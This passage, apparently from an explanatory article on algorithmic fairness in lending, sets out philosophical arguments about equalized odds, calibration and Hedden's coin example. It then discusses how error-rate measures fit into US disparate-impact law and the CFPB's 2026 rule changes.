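Different assumptions about what people deserve lead to different criteria. If everyone deserves the same, the argument leads to demographic parity. Heidari and colleagues also derive equal predictive values from a theory that ranks people against others in their own group, assuming that people deserve what the model predicts. They compare this assumption to drunk-driving laws, which punish drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash. On this view, the mathematical conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity reflects two incompatible moral assumptions, usually at most one of which is acceptable in a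 given setting. Heidari and colleagues don't recommend any single criterion.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, reaches equalized odds by comparing how much decisions benefit people. Suppose we want repayers to do equally well on average in both groups. Their average benefit is

benefit of refusal + TPR × (benefit of approval − benefit of refusal).

If approval and denial each affect repayers equally in both groups, and approval makes some difference to them, repayers' average benefit is the same across groups only when the true positive rates are equal. By the same reasoning, defaulters' average benefit is the same only when the false positive rates are equal. The argument holds whether a loan helps or harms a borrower who defaults, so people who disagree about that can still accept it. But they need a reason to compare applicants according to whether they would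 repay.

### Does a borrower who defaults deserve less?

Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have influenced the outcome in the data, and that this outcome may not reflect what people are responsible for. For example, a borrower may default after being laid off.

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 900 handle money carefully and would repay unless they lost their jobs. The other 100 would default even if they kept their jobs. A factory closes, and 100 of the careful people in Group B lose their jobs, while nobody in Group A does. The repayment rates are then 90% in Group A and 80% in Group B, as in the original example. The lender satisfies equalized odds with the lottery described earlier, approving 73% of repayers and 27% of defaulters in each group. If it approves the laid-off borrowers at the same rate as other defaulters, it approves 73% of the careful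 people in Group A but only 68% in Group B. Equally responsible people can therefore have unequal chances of approval under equalized odds.

Past exclusion causes a similar problem. If discrimination has left a group with less wealth and therefore more defaults, a model that predicted every default correctly would satisfy equalized odds but pass the effects of that discrimination on to another generation. *Fairness and Machine Fairness* concludes more generally that equalized odds tends to miss unfairness when a protected characteristic has affected people's qualifications.

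A lender could reply that it isn't judging what anyone deserves. It may care about repayment whatever causes a default, just as an airline may turn down a pilot who has lost their sight through no fault of their own. The principle in Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* allows this reply. It compares people who are equal in "the features that justify inequalities in outcomes", and a feature can justify unequal treatment without being deserved.

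This is a better foundation for equalized odds in lending, but when the lender makes its decision, it can't see who will repay. It sees only evidence such as income and payment history. If unequal treatment has to be justified by what the lender could have known, fairness would mean treating people with the same evidence alike, and people with the same eventual outcome may have had very different evidence.

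### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

In *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Many researchers describe a trade-off between equal false positive rates and calibration, but Long rejects the underlying assumption that both matter morally. A false positive in the COMPAS debate is a defendant wrongly rated as dangerous, which corresponds in lending to an applicant who is denied credit but would have repaid it.

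In lending terms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A lender treats someone unfairly because of their group only if belonging to that group makes their treatment worse.
2. When a lender uses accurate scores and one cutoff, an applicant's treatment depends on their own score and not on the scores of others in their group.
3. A group's FNR is an average over all its repayers, so it can be higher simply because more of them have low scores.
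4. A higher FNR therefore does not in itself make the lender's treatment of that group unfair.

In the earlier example, the lender refuses a larger share of repayers in Group D than in Group C, but it treats applicants with the same score alike. So a creditworthy person in Group D would gain nothing by moving to Group C with the same score.

Fleisher explains in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that Long also objects to closing the gap by making scores less accurate for a protected group, as in the earlier COMPAS example. Long's reason is that the group's members then face a greater risk of error and nobody else is better off.

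Long's argument is strongest when the evidence is beyond criticism. If the lender collects data that identify good borrowers well in Group C but poorly in Group D, borrowers in Group D who would repay can object to the choice of data. Treating everyone with a score of 0.60 alike doesn't answer their objection that better data would have given them a higher score. Long's argument shows that a gap in error rates need not be unfair, but the gap may still be a sign of something unfair, such as the lender's choice of data.

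### Coins in two rooms

Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* lists eleven criteria proposed as requirements of fairness, three for scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions, and describes a predictor that violates ten of them without being unfair to anyone.

Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to Room A or Room B. The coins are biased, and each has an accurate label giving its chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. In Hedden's example, the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

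| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labeled 0.75, 8 labeled 0.125 | 10 labeled 0.6, 10 labeled 0.4 |
| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| TPR | 9/10 | 6/10 |
| FPR | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| All predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
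| Average score of "heads people" | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of "tails people" | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The rooms differ on every row of the table after the second, and on the two remaining criteria, which are ratios of figures in the table. Half the people in each room are heads people, so differing base rates can't explain this. The rooms differ because Room B has more coins close to 0.5, which is the problem of infra-marginality again. None of the combined measures is zero either. The signed average index is 0.10, the balanced-accuracy gap and the mean absolute gap are both 0.20, and the larger gap is 0.30.

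Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. If a criterion is necessary for fairness, no perfectly fair predictor can violate it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria.

The conclusion is that none of those ten criteria is necessary for a predictor to be fair, where "fair" means not unfair to individuals because of their group. Hedden defends the second premise by pointing out that the predictor ignores the room, uses the one relevant feature, and makes the best predictions anyone could.

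The coin predictor can't violate the remaining criterion, calibration within groups, but that doesn't prove the criterion is necessary for fairness. Hedden supports it with a separate argument, that a score should be equally good evidence whichever group a person belongs to, and says only that it may be necessary. Hedden also accepts that violating one of the other ten criteria can be evidence of unfairness. The example shows only that such a violation isn't always unfair and doesn't always involve unfairness.

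### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that the coin predictor is fair but object to applying the result to models that predict one person's behavior from other people's. They give the analogy that if one kind of whale can be healthy without being blue, blueness isn't necessary for the health of whales in general, but it could still be necessary for another kind. Similarly, equal error rates could be unnecessary for the fairness of predictions in general but still necessary for the fairness of credit scores. They therefore deny that the conclusion settles the question for most real models, without denying any of the three premises.

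Viganò and colleagues think the source of the data matters because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Suppose one car insurer sets a person's premium using only that person's driving record, while another uses the accident records of people of the same age and sex, and so charges careful drivers for what others have done. Viganò and colleagues consider the second practice wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, such as a large benefit to society. Even then, they suggest, it might be fair only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups. They also suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that equalized odds might be the right way to define "proportionately".

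Their distinction applies to lending. Even a score built entirely from an applicant's own payment history relies on other borrowers' records to determine how much a missed payment should count. But a practice can need a justification without the error rates having to be equal. Someone could instead require equal numbers of errors, or the fewest errors overall.

Hedden's paper also has a version with real people, in which loan applicants are scored by any well-calibrated model of default and assigned to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the model isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. Such a model can be trained on other people's records, so the source of the data can't explain why the coin case is harmless. Fleisher offers another variation, in which the labels come from the past behavior of other coins from the same factory run.

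Viganò and colleagues could reply that race and sex have a social importance that rooms lack. Hedden agrees that racial groups differ from rooms, because racial groups have a history of oppression and membership in them affects people's lives. Group size also matters. If 100,000 people were randomly split between two rooms, the error rates in the rooms would almost certainly be very close. A large gap between two large racial groups must therefore have some cause other than chance, and the coin example gives an auditor no reason to stop looking for that cause.

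### Who counts as creditworthy?

A defender of equalized odds can instead deny the third premise. When the predictor reads the labels, no coin has landed, so nobody is a heads person or a tails person yet. If we count people as qualified when their coin favors heads, the predictor classifies everyone correctly, so both error rates are zero in both rooms and equalized odds holds.

In lending, this would mean comparing people who were good risks when they applied, whether or not they later repaid. It gives a better answer in the factory example, because a careful borrower who loses their job next year may still be a good risk today. But nobody can directly observe a person's chance of repaying. An auditor can see only whether people repaid, so the error rates in a normal audit don't measure this version of the criterion.

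Credit files are also less reliable than labels on coins. In Group D, rent records would have shown that 250 of the people who scored 0.60 were as safe as the 500 who scored 0.90. If being qualified means having at least an 80% chance of repaying, Group D has 750 qualified people, and a lender that ignores rent records refuses a third of them. If no further data could improve Group C's scores, the lender refuses no qualified people in that group. This gap does look unfair if the lender could easily have obtained the records, even though the original scores were perfectly calibrated.

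### Fair predictions and fair loans

Hedden's argument is mainly about predictions, but a lender also decides who gets a loan. Suppose "heads people" are borrowers who would repay and the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5. It then approves nine of the ten repayers in Room A and six of the ten in Room B. A repayer in Room B could accept that the lender read every label correctly and still object to how it distributed the loans. To make this objection, the repayer need not reject any of the three premises, only the claim that a fair prediction guarantees a fair allocation.

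This objection applies to lending better than the reply about coins does, because equal opportunity and equalized odds were rules about decisions from the start. Hedden answers that attaching payoffs to the predictions doesn't mean anyone is treated worse because of their room. Whether an error gap hurts a group also depends on what the decision does to people. In a case Fleisher reports, a court offers free anger-management counseling to defendants whom a model rates as likely to be violent. The model wrongly gives this rating to harmless men more often than to harmless women, but this seems fair because the rating brings help rather than punishment.

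If a decision harms a disadvantaged group, Hedden suggests that the best response may be to leave the predictions alone and change something else. A city can keep a congestion charge and cut taxes for poorer drivers to offset its effect on them. Similarly, a lender can keep accurate scores and use different cutoffs for different groups, if the law allows it.

Separating the two questions doesn't settle which equality the lender should aim for. The lender in the coin example could equalize TPRs by approving three-quarters of the people in Room B with a score of 0.4. The scores would stay calibrated and the room's TPR would rise to 0.9, but its FPR would rise from 0.4 to 0.85. Someone still has to argue that the repayers have a claim to those extra loans. It's hard to see what that claim would be in the coin example, but a group that banks used to exclude may have one because of that history.

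Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, builds a theory on the same separation. In this theory, a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups, and distributive justice adds further requirements. If predictive values are the shares of yes and no predictions that prove correct, Hedden's example counts against this criterion too, since 75% of the heads predictions are correct in Room A and 60% in Room B. Applying the criterion to scores would avoid the problem.

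### Can the two gaps be added together?

Even if neither error rate has to be equal across groups, a combined measure can still matter morally as a rough measure of how well each group does. In the table of advantages, a wrongful refusal counts as −1 and a bad loan as +1, so the average advantage is −FNR for repayers and +FPR for defaulters. The average of the two is (FPR − FNR)/2, and the difference in this figure between groups is the signed average index.

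For Model 2, the average advantage is (0.30 − 0.20)/2 = 0.05 in Group A and (0.40 − 0.30)/2 = 0.05 in Group B. Its index of zero therefore means that the groups do equally well on average. But the index assumes that half the applicants would repay, and it counts a bad loan as a benefit. With the true repayment rates, the average advantage equals the approval rate minus the repayment rate, which is −0.15 in Group A and −0.16 in Group B.

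If fairness requires both error rates to be equal, a measure that lets one gap cancel the other doesn't capture that requirement. Heidari and colleagues' version of equal opportunity applies separately to people who deserve a loan and people who don't. Under Model 2, the lender refuses more of Group B's repayers and approves more of its defaulters. A refused repayer gains nothing when someone else in the group gets a loan they can't repay.

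A simple test is whether a measure can improve just because one of the two gaps has grown. Suppose the TPR gap stays at −0.10 while the FPR gap changes:

| FPR gap | Signed average index | Balanced-accuracy gap | Mean absolute gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| +0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A lender whose model has equal FPRs but unequal TPRs can bring the signed average index to zero by approving more of Group B's defaulters, or the balanced-accuracy gap to zero by approving fewer. Either change makes the FPRs unequal and leaves the TPRs unequal, so the model no longer satisfies either half of equalized odds. Neither change lowers the mean absolute gap or the larger of the two gaps.

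The choice between the mean absolute gap and the larger of the two gaps depends on whether a lender may trade equal TPRs against equal FPRs. The mean absolute gap gives the same score to a model with two gaps of 0.10 as to one with a single gap of 0.20. This is reasonable if the lender may balance the two equalities against each other, although the equal weights still need to be justified. If repayers and defaulters each have a claim that the lender may not trade away, the larger gap is the better measure, because capping it limits both gaps. If only equal opportunity is required, the right measure is the TPR gap alone.

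### Definition, warning sign or target

Fleisher argues that much of the confusion comes from using the same criteria for different purposes. An auditor who calls a model unfair because its error rates differ is treating equal rates as necessary for fairness, while a developer who trains a model to equalize them and then calls it fair is treating them as sufficient. A definition of fairness would have to give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Fleisher proposes that the criteria are only evidence, and that how strong that evidence is depends on what else we know about the model and its use.

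**As a definition**, equal error rates fail on both counts. The coin predictor is fair without them. The lender that approved 95% of Group B at random satisfied equal opportunity without assessing anyone in that group. Calibration doesn't obviously do better. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration is enough to show unfair bias, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also raises the possibility that neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness. Fleisher mentions a credit model that overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only those so safe that they all get loans anyway. The scores aren't calibrated, yet nobody loses a loan. (If the lender also used them to set interest rates, those applicants would have a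 complaint.)

A gap in error rates is useful as a warning sign if unfair lenders show it more often than fair ones. Suppose an auditor thinks that 20% of lenders treat a group unfairly, and that 80% of those lenders have a TPR gap above 10 points. If 40% of fair lenders also have such a gap, because risk differs between their groups of applicants, finding one raises the probability of unfairness from 20% to 33%. If only 10% of fair lenders have one, the probability rises to 67%. These invented figures show why the same gap can be strong evidence in one market and weak evidence in another. A gap is not evidence of unfairness in the coin predictor, because we already know how that predictor works.

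Auditors looking for warning signs should keep the two gaps separate, because a combined score can hide them, as Models 1 and 2 showed.

Equal error rates are riskier as a target, because a lender can reach them in ways that help nobody. In the coin example, suppose the lender leaves its decisions in Room B unchanged, but in Room A randomly refuses 37% of the people with a score of 0.75 and approves 30% of those with a score of 0.125. On average, it now approves six of Room A's ten repayers instead of nine, and four of its ten defaulters instead of three. Its decisions in Room A are worse, and nobody in Room B is better off. Yet both rooms now have a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, so all four combined measures are zero. Because half the people in each room would repay, the decisions also meet all eight of the yes-or-no criteria on Hedden's list.

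*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) takes its title from the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper discusses when a fairness metric is appropriate and, as a separate question, whether it is morally acceptable to change a model to satisfy that metric. It uses the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues as its example.

Heidari and colleagues compared methods for predicting crime in 1,994 US communities. One method quickly closed the gaps in overprediction and underprediction between mainly white communities and the others. But it left the disadvantaged group with much lower average welfare than a method designed to raise the welfare of whichever group was worse off. Heidari and colleagues invented the welfare formulas for this illustration, so the size of the difference means little. Lenders face a similar choice, though, as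 the two ways of closing Model 1's TPR gap showed.

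## Error-rate measures in United States fair-lending law

Neither of the two main federal statutes on credit discrimination mentions the TPR or the FPR. A plaintiff who wanted to challenge a lender's model over a gap in either rate would normally have to present the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, but courts have long allowed them.

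### Two statutes and three steps

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, prohibits discrimination in any credit transaction on grounds that include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. The Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 covers housing, including mortgages, and also protects people with disabilities and families with children.

Neither the Fair Housing Act (FHA) nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) mentions disparate impact. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) describes how courts and agencies followed employment law in applying it to both. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the FHA in 2015. It has never decided whether ECOA allows them, but lower courts have accepted such claims.

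A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff shows that a particular policy disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. **Business justification.** The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need, for example because it improves predictions of repayment.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another policy would meet the same need with less disparity.

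Suppose the lender in the invented example uses a cutoff of 0.86, although it breaks even at 0.80. It approves 75% of Group A and 50% of Group B. A plaintiff could point to those approval rates, and the lender could reply that its scores predict repayment accurately. The plaintiff could then propose a cutoff of 0.80, which would give loans to 100 more people in Group B, of whom 80 would repay. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, the change would cost the lender nothing, so the lender would struggle to defend the higher cutoff.

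In practice, courts seldom reach the third step, and Caro and colleagues found very little guidance on it. An alternative scoring model must perform at least nearly as well as the lender's own, but no regulation defines how close it must be. The second step also favors lenders. As of 2022, according to Kumar and colleagues, nobody had successfully challenged credit scores on disparate-impact grounds. They attribute this partly to generous official interpretations of business necessity and partly to lenders' credible argument that scoring extends more credit to minority applicants than other methods do.

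### Which disparity do lenders measure?

Regulators have defined disparity in general terms, but their examples concern approvals and prices. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, gave the example of an income requirement that leads a lender to reject women and minority applicants more often. In a 2013 case against the car-loan company Ally, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Black borrowers paid a markup 0.29 percentage points higher than white borrowers with similar base rates did. Caro and colleagues reviewed a set of enforcement actions and private lawsuits and found that all of them measured disparities in approvals or prices.

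Lenders usually measure approval gaps with the adverse impact ratio (AIR), which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. With Group B as the protected group, the AIR is 60/75 = 0.80 for Model 1 and 64/75 = 0.85 for Model 2. Model 2 therefore looks better, although its additional loans all go to people who will default.

For interest rates, fees and credit limits, lenders use the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by a standard deviation. If the lender using Model 1 charges 8% to applicants who score 0.96 and 12% to those who score 0.80, everyone approved in Group A pays 8%, and borrowers in Group B pay about 8.7% on average. The standard deviation across all borrowers is about 1.05 percentage points, so the SMD is 0.64.

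In that example, borrowers with the same score pay the same rate, so the gap disappears if the analyst compares only people with equal scores. Such adjustments are disputed. Adjusting for income or credit history accounts for real differences between applicants, but it can also hide the effect of the policy that the plaintiff is challenging.

The choice between approvals and denials also changes how large a disparity looks. CFPB examiners often compared denial rates. Model 1 denies 40% of Group B and 25% of Group A, so a lender could report an AIR of 0.80 while an examiner reported that Group B's denial rate was 1.6 times Group A's.

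### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from employment discrimination law, where it is a benchmark for comparing selection rates. Kumar and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has not given official guidance on how to measure adverse impact under ECOA. Whether an AIR is above or below 0.80 therefore does not determine whether a lender broke the law.

Sampling error can change whether a model meets an exact AIR threshold, just as it can with the 0.1 tolerance for error gaps. Model 1's AIR is exactly 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 0.85 if the 2,000 applicants are a random sample.

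Even with unlimited data, the four-fifths rule would not show whether creditworthy people had equal access to loans. Among repayers, the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875, under both models. This is above the four-fifths threshold, but the lender refuses Group B's repayers one and a half times as often as Group A's.

### Comparing qualified applicants

Kumar and colleagues argue that equal opportunity fits credit law better than demographic parity does. Higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare how often a lender approves *qualified* applicants from each group, because information about creditworthiness is usually available. Equal opportunity makes a similar comparison, if "qualified" means the applicant would repay.

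Their argument depends on that definition. Courts and regulators usually judge qualifications by what the lender knew at the time of application, such as income and credit history, whereas equal opportunity defines them by later repayment. Under Model 1, applicants with the same score receive the same decision regardless of group, so a court that treated the score as the measure of qualification would find no disparity. A court that counted everyone who later repaid as qualified would find a TPR gap of 10 percentage points. The plaintiff would need to explain why a lender should have approved people it could not distinguish from likely defaulters using their records.

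A better argument for the plaintiff would be that the lender could have distinguished them with better data or a better model. The TPR gap would then be evidence of a less discriminatory alternative as well as of a disparity.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that no mathematical definition can settle whether a decision violates the law. They suggest using fairness measures as evidence in litigation, as part of a lender's own audits, or as goals when building a model. They add that error rates are only as meaningful as the repayment data. If a pandemic made people in one group default more often for reasons that are unlikely to recur, those defaults would be poor evidence of who will be creditworthy.

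In their view, approval rates deserve more weight when a model relies on unusual data. Courts and regulators accept that groups can differ in financial stability, so they tolerate differences in ordinary credit scores. But a lender might try to infer trustworthiness from how quickly someone scrolls through the terms of service. If nobody believes groups differ in trustworthiness, a gap in approval rates is hard to justify.

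### The case for differential validity

Caro and colleagues want the law to recognize differential validity as a second kind of disparity, alongside gaps in approvals and prices. Differential validity occurs when a lender identifies creditworthy applicants more accurately in one group than in another.

A lender could use highly accurate scores for one group and coin flips for the other, and approve half of each. The adverse impact ratio (AIR), which compares the groups' approval rates, would be 1.00. But every applicant who would repay would get a loan in the first group, and only half of them would in the second. A regulator who looked only at approval rates would miss this difference.

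They define validity broadly as how closely a lender's decisions match the outcomes that make a loan successful. This definition allows for several measures, and the balanced-accuracy gap could be one of them. For simplicity, they use the TPR, so differential validity becomes a violation of equal opportunity.

Caro and colleagues describe two harms that arise when scores are less accurate for a group. Some members get scores that are too low, so lenders refuse them or charge them too much. Others get scores that are too high and receive loans they can't repay. An approval-rate gap shows only the net effect of these errors. Caro and colleagues cite research by Blattner and Nelson (Nelson is one of the three authors) suggesting that scores are noisier for racial and ethnic minorities, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or contain less information. Lending on noisy scores also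 adds noise to the data that lenders use to build later models.

Competition between lenders may not solve the problem. A lender loses money on its own bad loans, but it does not bear all the harm to society from refusing people who would have repaid. Lending to minority groups may also be less profitable, or their repayment may be more expensive to predict accurately. This resembles Hardt and colleagues' argument that lenders have too little reason to improve their predictions for small groups.

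The proposal's main legal basis is ECOA's stated purpose of making credit "equally available to all credit-worthy customers". Caro and colleagues take this to mean that creditworthy people in a protected group should not depend more heavily on chance. They also cite a provision that lets lenders consider age only in a scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". The third basis is that the CFPB required regular tests of both adverse impact and predictive accuracy by group when it issued a no-action letter to the online lender Upstart in 2020.

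These sources show that accuracy is relevant to fair lending, but not that the law requires equal accuracy. The sentence about creditworthy customers originally ended with "without regard to sex or marital status". A lender could read that as an instruction to ignore those characteristics, and ignoring them might leave error rates unequal. The provision on age concerns whether a system predicts well overall, and the Upstart letter required one company to run tests but set no limit on the results.

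### Why the TPR alone is not enough

A lender can equalize TPRs by approving one group at random, so the TPR is a weak measure of validity. Suppose the lender keeps Model 1 for Group A but approves 75% of Group B at random. The table compares this policy with the two models and the two ways of achieving equal opportunity described earlier.

| Policy | AIR | TPR gap | Group B borrowers who default | Balanced accuracy in Group B |
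|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 80 | 0.65 |
| Equal TPRs by refusing more of Group A | 0.91 | 0 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Equal TPRs by approving more of Group B | 0.98 | 0 | 93 | 0.67 |
| Lottery for Group B | 1.00 | −0.05 | 150 | 0.50 |

The lottery has the best AIR, and its TPR gap is half as large as Model 1's, although it uses none of the lender's information about Group B. A regulator who checked only these two numbers would prefer the lottery to Model 1. In the original coin-flip example, the TPR shows the problem only because the accurate lender approves every repayer in the other group.

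An earlier proposal by Caro and Nelson, *The Arity of Disparity* (2024), avoids this weakness by counting any difference in approval rates among repayers or among defaulters as differential accuracy. The lottery would fail under this definition because it approves 75% of defaulters in Group B, compared with 30% in Group A. The definition corresponds to equalized odds, while the 2025 article concentrates on equal opportunity, although Caro and colleagues acknowledge there that a regulator could also measure how well a lender avoids approving people who will default.

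### Conflicts and missing outcomes

Caro and colleagues concede that equal approval rates and equal validity can conflict. Suppose a lender uses Model 2 and a plaintiff proposes Model 1 as an alternative. Model 1 approves as many Group B repayers as Model 2 but half as many Group B defaulters. Switching to Model 1 would raise the lender's profit from 840 to 1,000 units. But it would also lower the adverse impact ratio from 0.85 to 0.80, so a court that measured discrimination by approval rates would not regard Model 1 as less discriminatory.

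When repayment rates differ between groups, equal error rates usually still leave a gap in approval rates. With the equalized odds lottery described earlier, the gap is about 4.5 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio (AIR) is 0.93.

Caro and Nelson propose addressing the conflict at the third step of a disparate-impact case. A lender would choose the most profitable combination of model and data, subject to a limit on its disparities in approval rates and accuracy. The limit would depend on the model's overall performance. In their view, a lender that stayed within it would already have adopted a less discriminatory alternative and so would not be liable. This would make compliance more predictable, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each disparity.

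Caro and colleagues also concede that error rates are hard to measure, because the outcomes of refused applicants are missing. Caro and Nelson suggest the remedies discussed earlier: repayment of other loans, approvals by competing lenders, and random approvals, which they would make part of compliance examinations. The 2025 article leaves both the weighting and the measurement for future work.

These measures are also hard to fit into a court case. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending model, objected in a 2021 report that many fairness proposals do not address the three steps of disparate-impact analysis. Caro and colleagues quote this objection and try to answer it by treating differential validity as a disparity that a lender can justify or reduce.

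Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues defined it, is harder to fit into disparate-impact law because it requires equal TPRs, whatever the reason for a gap or the cost of closing it. The law allows a lender to keep a disparity if the lender has a good business reason and no comparable alternative exists. A TPR gap therefore could not decide a case on its own, but it could serve as evidence at the first step and help to compare alternatives at the third.

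### What lenders say they do

For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists, such as vendors, about how financial institutions test their models. Their accounts describe practice before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules. The sample did not include smaller institutions or state regulators, and some participants may have left things out because the subject is legally sensitive.

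Every participant from an institution subject to fair-lending law described a compliance team. These institutions usually begin by rating the risk of each model, and models that directly affect consumers get the most scrutiny. Staff then check whether any input is a protected characteristic or a close proxy for one. Some firms keep green, yellow and red lists of acceptable, questionable and forbidden variables.

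For the riskiest models, firms also test for disparate impact. Participants listed the AIR, the SMD and marginal effects, which measure how much belonging to a group changes an applicant's chance of denial. These compare decisions or prices, not errors. One institution instead compared the default rates that a model predicted for each group with past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the difference between groups. That test would miss serious differences in accuracy, because a model would pass even if it gave everyone in a group the same score, equal to the group's repayment rate.

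Some of these firms already judge a model's overall performance by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference between the TPR and the FPR at any cutoff. They could measure differential validity by calculating the KS separately for each group, which would show for which groups the model distinguishes repayers from defaulters less well. For Model 1's scores, the KS is 0.50 in both groups, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.75.

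When a firm finds a disparity, it usually looks for an alternative model by removing one variable at a time and retraining. Many participants thought this "drop-one" method no longer worked for complex models. One likely reason is that several variables together can reveal a person's race even if none does so alone. A few firms instead build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

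Firms also differ in how much performance they will give up, and some accept no loss. One participant described modelers who treated a change of 0.000001 in the area under the ROC curve as meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Business executives usually make the final decision, and they can reject the fair-lending team's advice and accept the legal risk.

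Participants blamed much of this variation on a lack of guidance. Regulators expected firms to test their models and search for alternatives, but did not specify a test, a threshold or an acceptable loss of performance. One engineer said there was "no black and white, right or wrong, answer here". Some firms used this freedom to try better methods. Others did the minimum. One lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it expected that it could justify the models.

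More detailed guidance might not have helped. The CFPB's description of BISG, the method for estimating race from names and addresses, led many firms to adopt it, but Black and colleagues think its availability also discouraged firms from asking people their race. If the CFPB had similarly set a limit for the AIR, lenders might have tested only whether they met it.

### When correcting a gap becomes disparate treatment

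A lender that finds a TPR gap may not be able to close it with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely to be accepted in credit because ECOA prohibits using protected characteristics in credit decisions. The same objection applies to using separate models for each group.

Suppose the lender approves a third of the people in Group B who score 0.60, to match Group A's TPR. It would refuse anyone in Group A with that score. If the groups are racial, an applicant in Group A could complain of disparate treatment, even though the lender meant to reduce a disparity.

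It is less certain whether lenders may use race only to train a model, which could then make decisions without knowing any new applicant's race. Some scholars worry that adjusting a model in this way is still disparate treatment or resembles a racial quota. The legal scholar Kim, whom Kumar and colleagues cite, argues that methods that remove bias from a process, such as correcting faulty data, are lawful, but that methods that work like quotas will probably attract close legal scrutiny.

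Many lenders avoid the question by keeping information about race away from the people who build their models. At some firms, the modelers may not see the results of the disparate-impact tests. Engineers told Black and colleagues that they would learn that a model had failed but not why. One firm gives modelers an automatic bias test but limits how often they can run it, because someone could infer demographic information from the results of many runs.

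Other firms compromise by letting modelers build many candidate models without using race and then use demographic data to choose among them. Black and colleagues think that lenders interpret the ban on disparate treatment too broadly, and that legal review might permit more of the methods researchers have developed. The interviews cover what firms consider risky and don't establish how a court would rule.

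A lender can also change a cutoff for everyone, which avoids using race. In the invented example, lowering the cutoff from 0.86 to 0.80 raises the AIR from 0.67 to 0.80. But lowering it further to 0.72 would add 250 approvals, all in Group A, and reduce the AIR to 0.60. A lender has to test each change, because a more lenient policy does not always narrow the gap.

ECOA makes one explicit exception to the general rule by allowing special purpose credit programs, which can expand lending to groups that have lacked access to credit. Few lenders had used them when Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2022, and the federal government has since restricted them.

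### What agencies enforce and what courts hold

The federal government began to retreat from disparate-impact enforcement in April 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give it a low priority. The CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B that November. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the changes, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2026), but the CFPB adopted them as proposed.

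The CFPB published its final rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The rule removes the "effects test", Regulation B's name for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center says the test had been in the regulation since 1977. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and adds limits on special purpose credit programs.

ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, and the CFPB reasoned that this phrase does not refer to the effects of an action (KPMG, 2026). The agency also noted that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate-impact claims (Winthrop & Weinstine, 2026).

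In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ended its enforcement of disparate-impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). The FTC shares responsibility for ECOA and oversees nonbank lenders, so its decision matters especially for online lenders.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued over the CFPB rule in federal district court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Rouzer, writing for NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs, says they object to all three changes. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their case as the second against the rule.

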